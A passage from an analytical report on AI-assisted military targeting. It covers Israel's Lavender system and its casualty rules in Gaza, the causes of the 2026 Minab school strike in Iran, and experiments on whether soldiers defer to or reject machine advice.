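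| Software flags a relative whose calls resemble a militant's | Right objective, weak model | Proof that the labels themselves were wrong |
| Officers apply a neighbourhood average to one house | Wrong objective | Proof that commanders knew how far off it was and accepted that |
| Officers may risk up to 20 civilians for a junior militant | Objective pursued as intended | Proof that commanders misunderstood the order |

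The last row has the best evidence. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilians in each attack. The Times verified the orders with officers familiar with their content. Previously, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilians and rarely ten or more. The IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed, citing the scale of the Hamas attack and the group's use of tunnels and civilian areas, and said its forces had followed the law. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have supplied names for strikes under this order. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, "not because the machines are malfunctioning".

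Thresholds are a less clear case. Sylvia (2025) treats the threshold as a choice that determines how discriminate a campaign is, and argues that the IDF used AI to expand its targeting rather than refine it. If commanders lowered the threshold knowing that more civilians would appear on the list, that was policy. But the only reported accuracy test took place about two weeks into the war. If nobody repeated it at lower thresholds, commanders may have deliberately chosen a longer list believing that its error rate was 10% when it was much higher.

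An officer who used the occupancy model in October 2023 might have believed that it was roughly right. By November, American officers and analysts in Israel's air force were warning about its errors or asking for more drone surveillance, but little changed for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments. Continuing to use the model after those warnings looks more like a decision to accept its errors. The military also began to tighten some rules in November. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat.

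Software and policy also depended on each other. An order to pursue every member of Hamas's military wing would have had little effect if analysts could investigate only a few dozen people, and a long list of names would have led to fewer deaths under the old casualty limits. Gaza is therefore relevant to the argument that faster targeting removes a practical restraint, but it is also hard to tell how much of the destruction the software caused.

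### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Company records have since provided evidence that does not rely on anonymous soldiers. An Associated Press investigation, AP (2025), reviewed internal company information and found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled between then and July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. These figures show rapid growth in commercial AI use, but not how many strikes it influenced. By E.'s account, the mass bombing of junior militants had ended months before the March peak, so the two were probably not closely connected.

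Israeli officers have spoken more openly about the data systems they used in the 2026 campaign in Iran and Lebanon. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the military's Matzpen software unit, said that everyone from headquarters to the soldier or pilot now had "the same system with the same data". Shared data should help units coordinate and avoid hitting their own side. But if the shared record wrongly lists a man as a militant, the analyst, the commander and the pilot can all make the same mistake because they rely on the same record.

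## The Minab school strike of February 2026

An out-of-date entry in an American target database appears to have led to the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war against Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late October, so most of the evidence about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

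### A school on a former base

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force separate from the regular army. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers also removed nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the dividing wall to 2015 and notes a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. The base was still less than 100 yards away, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

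AP (2026) reconstructed the morning of the attack. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab telephoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Accounts of when the missiles hit differ by about half an hour. The provincial governor said 10:45, but a teacher who survived remembered the first explosion at around 11:16, according to Airwars (2026). The later time fits better with the first social media posts, which appeared shortly after 11:30.

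Airwars concludes that at least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy. AP found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself. The New York Times verified a video showing a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next to the school, and only the United States used Tomahawks in this war.

The death toll is uncertain. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at 157 to 168. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official Iranian toll from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old foetus. Some reports still cite Iranian state media for a toll of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. That may be a misreading, since 168 was originally the figure for all the dead. The school taught both boys and girls, though many reports call it a girls' school. The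 prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

### The database entry and the missed note

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has its own number, and one agency is responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for this site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The DIA data that reached Central Command labelled the school building a military target. One of the Post's sources said the label was "factory", while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

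In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

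The note was one of several chances to correct the entry. According to The Decoder, the military reviewed the building several times without updating the database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. If reviewers compared the entry only with the file behind it, each review would have made the entry look more reliable without adding new information.

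Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The images were reportedly seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, and the wall, separate entrances and playground were all there by then. If that date is right, an analyst who looked closely could have seen that the site was a school. It is more likely that nobody looked closely, or that the label was much older than the images.

### How the explanation changed

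On 11 March, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data. Officials told the paper that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely. NPR reported that the military had opened a formal investigation that would include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026).

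A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in Semafor that people had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Its sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Much of their account described usual practice, such as what reviewers "would have" done in the last 24 to 48 hours, so the article is better evidence of how the process should work than of what happened to this target.

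In early July, AP reported that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, and that target developers did not know of it. Days later, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date. Its three sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

Bloomberg's investigation followed in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that Bloomberg attributed the strike to outdated intelligence and imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI under time pressure. The headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one of several contributing causes. Kalinin's (2026) Russian-language summary of the same investigation, *Удар США по школе в Иране*, also describes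 a combination of failures.

The September account adds to the March account without necessarily contradicting it. People maintained the database badly, and people also decided how far to trust the software. Officials have said very little of this on the record.

| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
| An American missile hit the school | Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the two; the government has not formally accepted responsibility |
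| The target data were out of date | Unnamed officials; President Trump has said only that this is "possible" |
| An analyst noticed the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Three unnamed sources |
| Cuts halted work on the no-strike list | Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, by name |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |

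*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports Cooper's statement. Cooper also told Congress that the school stood on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, according to Anadolu Ajansı (2026). This claim is hard to reconcile with images showing a walled-off school with its own entrances. Trump first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us".

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission had "reasonable grounds to believe" that American forces had attacked indiscriminately, which is a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

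Unnamed sources may also have reasons to favour a particular explanation. The old-data explanation puts the blame on the DIA, while the ignored-warnings explanation puts it on Central Command. Former civilian-protection staff have reason to emphasise the cuts, and Palantir has reason to emphasise the data. These motives don't make the claims wrong, and several of the claims are compatible, but only the full report could show how much each failure contributed.

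Central Command has had that report for months. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The investigator, a general from outside Central Command, had already submitted findings in April, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A US official attributed the delay to a need to examine failures that went back years.

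Within a week, the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. But by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Some of Cohen's sources said leaders feared another embarrassing DIA assessment, while the US official said the independent investigation had replaced the third stage. Central Command restricted the interview material to a few officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran may not have learned what went wrong.

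### Three explanations and the evidence for them

The table compares three possible explanations with the evidence one would expect if each were true.

| Explanation | Expected evidence | Reported so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A data error that would have happened without AI | A false entry older than the software, and similar mistakes in earlier wars | Both |
| A specification failure in the workflow | Targets could pass without a current check, and staff were under pressure to produce many of them quickly | Bypassed warnings and a rush to deliver lists, but no order setting a number |
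| Automation bias among reviewers | Reviewers who could have checked relied on the software instead | Some staff expected Maven to catch stale data, but no logs or interviews are public |

The false entry was a data error that could have occurred without AI. The building was last part of the base in about 2015, before the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

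A close precedent is the 1999 airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, which killed three Chinese citizens. Old maps and poor analysis had led the CIA to mistake the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin".

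Maven may have played a part in selecting the false entry for attack. People familiar with the planning told the Post that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance, but they did not say whether it suggested the school site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, it did. Neither Erfan nor Kalinin mentions such a recommendation, so the claim needs better support.

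Planners might well have chosen the site without AI, because Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority. The error would therefore probably have occurred anyway. This is less certain than the conclusion that the false entry did not come from AI, partly because a force working more slowly might not have included a naval base in Minab among its first targets.

Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software with access to current images and public maps, but a model working only from the official database would probably have repeated the false label. An analyst had already identified the site correctly in 2019, and the military failed to pass the finding on.

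Using a count of targets struck as an objective is a specification failure because the count does not measure whether an attacker did everything feasible to verify those targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites that duty in this case. If the school building was the intended point of impact, the strike would have been a success by that measure, and removing the school from a list of 1,000 targets would have reduced the total by only 0.1%.

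American doctrine also leaves a gap by making vetting optional. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone began formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The workflow included checks for old data. When DIA data are old, officers are supposed to update them with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The military's target-development platform also contained alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which describes CNN's report. Senior officials received messages that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead out of "expediency"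 because they did not want to delay the target lists significantly, according to Common Dreams.

The military had a rule calling for current information, but commanders could approve targets without following it. Whether this was a specification failure or a policy choice depends on what they knew. Commanders couldn't tell from a warning that an entry was old that the building was a school. They may have assumed that old entries for fixed military sites were nearly always still correct. If so, they misjudged how well the list represented lawful targets, which would be a specification failure. If they expected a few serious mistakes and accepted them to attack more sites at once, it was a policy choice.

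Reporters have described the hurry, but not a quota for targets or superiors who judged staff by how many they produced. Hegseth's January strategy measured the speed of AI projects, which is different from rewarding a target cell for its output. The case for a specification failure would be much stronger if the Pentagon's report showed that staff had to meet a daily quota while nobody tracked how many old entries they had rechecked.

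The main evidence for automation bias is Bloomberg's report that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they may have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the entry was sound. Their expectation was natural, since Maven combines data from more than 150 sources. But combining data doesn't expose a contradiction if the contradictory note is in a system with no connection to the target database, or if nobody has programmed the software to look for contradictions.

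Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It later added checks of this kind to Maven. That shows the checks were feasible, but not that Central Command had asked for them before the war or that their absence caused the strike.

CNN's account seems to suggest the opposite, because commanders who bypass an automated warning are not deferring to a machine. But the two accounts could describe different people, such as a commander who dismissed a general warning about old data and a lower-level analyst who trusted Maven to find specific errors. The number of warnings is not public, but if hundreds of entries carried the same alert, it would have done little to direct attention to Minab, and staff might have stopped taking it seriously.

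Trusting the database is not necessarily automation bias, since people entered most of its records by hand. The planners in 1999 similarly trusted the CIA and had no AI to defer to. Reviewers who saw only outdated information had little reason to doubt it, much like the Patriot crew in 2003, who had no independent way to check their system's label.

To show automation bias, investigators would need records of what each reviewer saw, how long they spent on the target and whether they could have opened a recent image. Evidence that the same reviewers checked old entries more carefully without Maven would be even more useful. The Pentagon's interviews may cover some of this. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that a person probably made the final decision, but all three explanations allow for that.

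### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

A Pentagon programme that began in 2022 assigned around 200 people to reducing civilian harm, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of this effort was gone by the start of the war. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. A US official told WHYY that the cut at Central Command was two-thirds. Both accounts could be right if the official counted the refilled posts.

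Before a campaign, these specialists would have mapped where civilians lived, worked and went to school, and would have checked and updated the no-strike list. Bryant, who worked at the centre, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on that list. That work could have given the military another way to find the school, because a no-strike entry could have conflicted with the false military entry and prompted someone to investigate. Maps had marked the school since at least 2013 and it appeared in Iranian business listings, so it was not hard to find.

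Bloomberg reports that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. This is unsurprising, since the team had only one person. If a quick search of public maps took ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, or roughly three weeks of long working days. Ten people could do it in about 17 hours each.

A full team might still have missed the mistake. The entry was already wrong when the programme began in 2022, and Bryant says it was well known before the cuts that the no-strike list was out of date. It is not publicly known whether the school was on the list. Critics of the programme argued that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders slower to act. The Minab strike counts against the first argument, because the existing procedures failed to identify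 a visible school over several years.

In a letter described by AP, more than 45 senators said staff and budget cuts had deprived commands of resources to prevent civilian harm. The cuts removed people whose job included looking for errors like the false entry, although they did not create it. The cuts came about a year before a war in which the military needed to check a great many targets.

### How much of the blame belongs to tempo

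Bloomberg reported that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, and Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Planners had added hundreds of locations to the target set in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them. Analysts could not update all the old information before the strikes began.

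These figures help explain why someone might skip a check. But if comparing an old entry with a recent image takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 32 analysts could finish in two eight-hour shifts each. The DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. Many would have been busy with other work, the full list was probably longer than 1,000, and some sites would need more than half an hour, but a basic check of the first day's fixed targets still looks feasible with some planning.

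The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war. Surprise is a good reason to hit aircraft, ships and mobile launchers at once, before they move, and delaying the whole attack could have given Iran time to prepare. But without postponing the war, commanders could have held back the old entries that carried warnings, attacked the rest and checked the remaining buildings over the following days. The military disadvantage of waiting to attack those buildings would depend on how many entries carried warnings.

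The pace of operations poorly explains why the error went uncorrected before 2026. The wall was built about a decade before the strike, and the analyst's note was almost seven years old. Reviewers examined the building several times when there was no campaign and still left the entry unchanged. More time would not necessarily have helped if they had spent it consulting the same file. On the public evidence, poor record-keeping caused the error, and haste probably removed the last good chance to correct it.

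The Pentagon could make that division more precise by publishing how many old entries analysts rechecked before the war and how many of those they removed. If they removed one in 20, skipping the rest was obviously dangerous. At one in 5,000, commanders had more reason to think the remaining entries were safe, though they would still have had a duty to check what they feasibly could.

Tempo also affected how many people died. The missiles hit within about two hours of the first bombs on Tehran, while teachers were still waiting for parents to arrive. Iran had already ordered its schools to close, so the same strike a day later would probably have hit an almost empty building.

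## Experiments: when people follow or reject machine advice

Researchers can't easily tell from a real strike whether reviewers deferred to software, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. An experiment can supply that comparison by withholding machine advice from some participants. Researchers also know the right answer to each question, and they can make the advice wrong on purpose. Five studies have tried something like this with simulated military decisions, and at first sight their results conflict. In one, people reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed with them. In another, software labels had no detectable effect on what officer cadets did, even when the labels were wrong.

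### Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

The largest study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly obscured picture was friendly or hostile. They had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten test rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer.

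The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time, and more often when the source was described as well tested. The human was more persuasive than the algorithm when both were described as well tested, but less persuasive when both were described as still in testing.

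The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25%, for people with a moderate background in AI. It was 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Switching is not the same as automation bias, though, because the advice is meant to correct wrong answers. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source that has "undergone extensive testing and training", so much of the switching may have been sensible given what participants knew.

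*What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 West Point cadets, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, and the civilians got 52%. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. The cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and the civilians in 45.1%. The paper concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

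### What the West Point percentages count

That conclusion depends on which trials the percentages are based on. The paper counts only the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice by eye. It gives totals of 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, which match the number of easier rounds with AI advice, whether correct or wrong. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in that half.

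A separate analysis covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The estimated chance of following the advice is 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), about twice the headline rates. The gap between the groups remains, and the intervals do not overlap.

Even these figures include people who had already chosen the wrong answer when the AI agreed with them, so they had no reason to switch. If participants were right as often as in the practice rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 200 of the cadets' trials and 410 of the civilians'. The cadets switched to the wrong answer 20 times (about 10%) and the civilians 143 times (about 35%). These estimates are rough because the practice rounds were easier than the test.

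A bigger problem with the aversion figure is that the paper counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer therefore seems to count as having rejected the advice. Of the roughly 258 trials in which cadets received correct advice, the paper classes 229 as aversion. At their practice accuracy, cadets would already have been right in about 200 of the 258. That leaves about 30 real rejections, or 6% of all trials instead of 44%. The same calculation for civilians gives about 300 rejections, or 19%.

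If that is roughly right, the cadets were better than the civilians at both using good advice and resisting bad advice. According to the paper, its measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. The finding about bad advice is much more reliable, but the reason for it is unclear. West Point teaches cadets about AI, which may have helped. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI tools, and 55% of those invited did not complete it.

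Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and it hardly mattered whether the source was an AI or a human. The researchers set the correctness of the advice at random, so the description had no connection with accuracy, yet the paper treats the result as good calibration. In the field, describing a system as well tested could make officers more deferential even if the tests had measured the wrong thing.

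### Approving a strike proposed by software

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, has the most relevant participants, 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers ran two experiments using a replica they built of a decision-support system used in targeting. The abstract, reproduced in a blog post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (*AI for Military Support*, 2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

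Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The team found no evidence of automation bias. On its University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team had asked whether personnel would defer more to AI because it seems objective, or less because of its limitations.

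This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence of whether they would catch a mistake. Suppose that officers approve 80% of strikes proposed by analysts and 70% of those proposed by software. They trust the software less, but they could still be approving most of its wrong proposals. Comparing the two rates also can't show whether officers defer to both sources. The lower rate may not even reflect aversion to software, because more caution is the right response if the software makes more mistakes than analysts do.

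The researchers also tested the effect of explanatory data, meaning more detail about the basis for a recommendation. Shereshevsky writes that this "eliminated the gap" between software and human officers, but the abstract says only that it reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. The abstract's wording is safer, because a gap too small to detect may still exist.

Approval rates alone can't show whether more detail persuaded officers to accept good nominations or bad ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review of research on automation bias which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI. When the system relies on a flawed proxy, an explanation can be true and sound convincing even though the nomination is wrong. For example, a man may be in a chat group with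 three known militants and still be a civil defence worker. To test whether explanations help in such cases, researchers would have to include wrong nominations, some with details that expose the mistake and some with details that make the nomination look sound.

The Israeli result and the testimony that officers in Gaza approved names from Lavender in 20 seconds could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Participants in an experiment decide for themselves how far to trust the software, whereas the officers described a procedure in which their superiors had already made most of that decision.

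### Labels on a video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues came closer to observing behaviour in combat. They showed 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy 12 video clips each, every clip about 20 seconds long. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away, and could shoot an approaching stranger by moving a crosshair and clicking. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

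Some clips had labels like those an object detector produces, and these were sometimes wrong. The other clips had no labels. In one series the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. The labels had no statistically significant effect on how often cadets made the right decision.

In the first series, cadets' accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger was carrying. If the estimates are read as an ordinary logit model, which predicts the odds of a right decision, cadets watching the sharper footage chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. They therefore shot most of the people carrying cameras. A correct label could have prevented many mistakes, but the study could not detect that it did.

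One likely reason is that the researchers had told cadets the labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer the evidence of their own eyes to second-hand information. The sample was small, so the labels may have had an effect that the study did not detect. In the sharper clips of the second series, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39. That is compatible with anything from a slight fall in the odds of a right decision to odds more than three times the average for that series. Cadets were right about 95% of the time in those clips, so the labels had little room to improve their decisions.

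### A robot that disagreed at random

The strongest evidence of deference comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants imagined they were operating an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

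In the first experiment, 135 people from a university sample worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 people took part online and reversed 67.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than guessing. The robot had told them it was fallible, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

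The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their answers 67.9% of the time with the talking humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box. Participants' own confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answers had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed them.

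Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is accurate in that the advice was random, but participants did not know that. They had an uncertain memory of a symbol that had vanished, no way to check it and no feedback on earlier rounds. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of five and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been as good as they thought, changing their answers would have improved their results. The experiment therefore shows more about what people do when they cannot check advice than about whether they ignore evidence in front of them.

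### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict disappears when one looks at what each team measured and whether participants could check the advice.

| Study | What researchers measured | Could participants check the advice? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Changing an answer after advice | Yes, against the picture, in easier rounds | 23% of answers changed |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Switching to wrong AI advice | Yes, in the rounds counted | 8.3% of cadets' trials and 18.2% of civilians' |
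| *Black Box Warfare* | Approving a strike, by source | Partly, when they received more detail | Lower approval for software |
| Dobos and colleagues | Right decision, by type of label | Yes, by watching the video | No detectable effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Reversing an answer after contradiction | No | 58.3% and 67.3% reversed |

People deferred to the machine most when they had only memory to rely on. Deference was low among cadets who could look at an aircraft or a video for themselves. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and warnings. But being able to check the evidence could explain much of the difference, which makes the low rates less reassuring for targeting. A reviewer who sees a name and a score is in a position closer to the drone player's than to the gunner's, unless there is time to open the original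 intelligence.

The measures can also give different results for the same person. An officer may approve fewer AI nominations than human ones, and so look averse, but still miss the one nomination that is based on an outdated record. General distrust makes people reject more nominations, but it doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. An officer who turns down every tenth name without checking it will reject about the same share of real targets as of false ones.

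### Time pressure

The aircraft experiments had time limits, but they cannot show how time pressure affects deference to advice. Horowitz and Kahn varied the time limit (7 or 10 seconds) together with how much of the aircraft was hidden, and report only the combined effect, which they call "difficulty". Participants switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The time limit, the hidden features or both could explain this, as could the order of the rounds, since the harder ones always came last. The West Point study has the same design and also reports no separate effect of time. Moreover, the time limit applied to the first identification, which participants made before they saw any advice.

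A medical experiment isolates time pressure better. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) examined how people estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image with AI help. It measured reliance from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it completely. Average reliance was 0.49 over 280 estimates without time pressure and 0.55 over 280 with it, while confidence hardly changed. The difference in reliance is small. If a pathologist first estimates 40% and the AI suggests 60%, reliance of 0.49 would give a final answer of 49.8%, and 0.55 would give 51%. The paper says only that reliance "may intensify".

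Puzzle-solvers with a chatbot, by contrast, were no more likely to follow its wrong answers when they had only 30 seconds. The drone players, who deferred most of all, had no time limit on their answers. So there is some evidence that haste makes people defer to machines, but less than the popularity of that belief suggests. Haste can do damage even if it doesn't make people defer more, because reviewers with less time may find fewer mistakes, which is all that the invented example with the two thresholds assumed.

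Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer may matter more than how much time they have. The aircraft and drone experiments made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier evidence that this reduces overreliance, partly because it slows people down. Its researchers expected time pressure to increase overreliance when the advice came first, but not necessarily when it came second. In targeting, the nomination normally comes before the reviewer's own judgment, so the aircraft and drone experiments may understate how much a hurried reviewer would defer.

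### Accurate aids and falling vigilance

There is firmer evidence that people watch a machine less closely when it is nearly always right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly those that gave no explanation for their behaviour. In one experiment, people noticed more of the automation's failures when it failed often, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. A review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* likewise found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

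*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies showing that people cannot sustain attention efficiently for hours and become worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals. It also links poor monitoring to complacency about reliable systems. Mind wandering may not be the cause, since *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that it did not depend on how reliable the automation was. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, a review of bias in medical AI, states that overload and fatigue make complacency worse, but this is a reviewer's judgement, not an experimental result.

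Paying less attention to a reliable machine can be reasonable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* explains that models of how people monitor machines assume people weigh the value of looking at something against the effort it takes.

A hypothetical example shows when complacency becomes dangerous. Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 10% are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, so 40 get through. A better version is wrong only 1% of the time, and reviewers grow so used to this that they catch just 20% of its mistakes. Eight get through, so the better version is still safer. If the force then moves to unfamiliar terrain and the error rate returns to 10%, 80 mistakes per 1,000 nominations get through until the reviewers notice, twice as many as with the worse software. Complacency does most harm when accuracy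 falls without warning, as it did in the Air Force test in which the program's confidence stayed at 90%.

Most of this research concerns people who supervise a machine and wait for it to fail, such as pilots on autopilot. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes their work as a shift from active control to passive supervision, with very few but critical interventions. A reviewer who must approve or reject each name has a more active role. The closer parallel in targeting is an officer who relies on software to raise an alarm, as some Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike. The experiments on strike decisions provide almost no evidence about this kind of reliance. In the West Point study, participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answers, so the study could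 measure mistakes people made by following advice but not mistakes they made because no advice came.

### What officers say about trust

Surveys reach more senior people than most experiments do. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it from one to five. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This method, called a conjoint survey, shows how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

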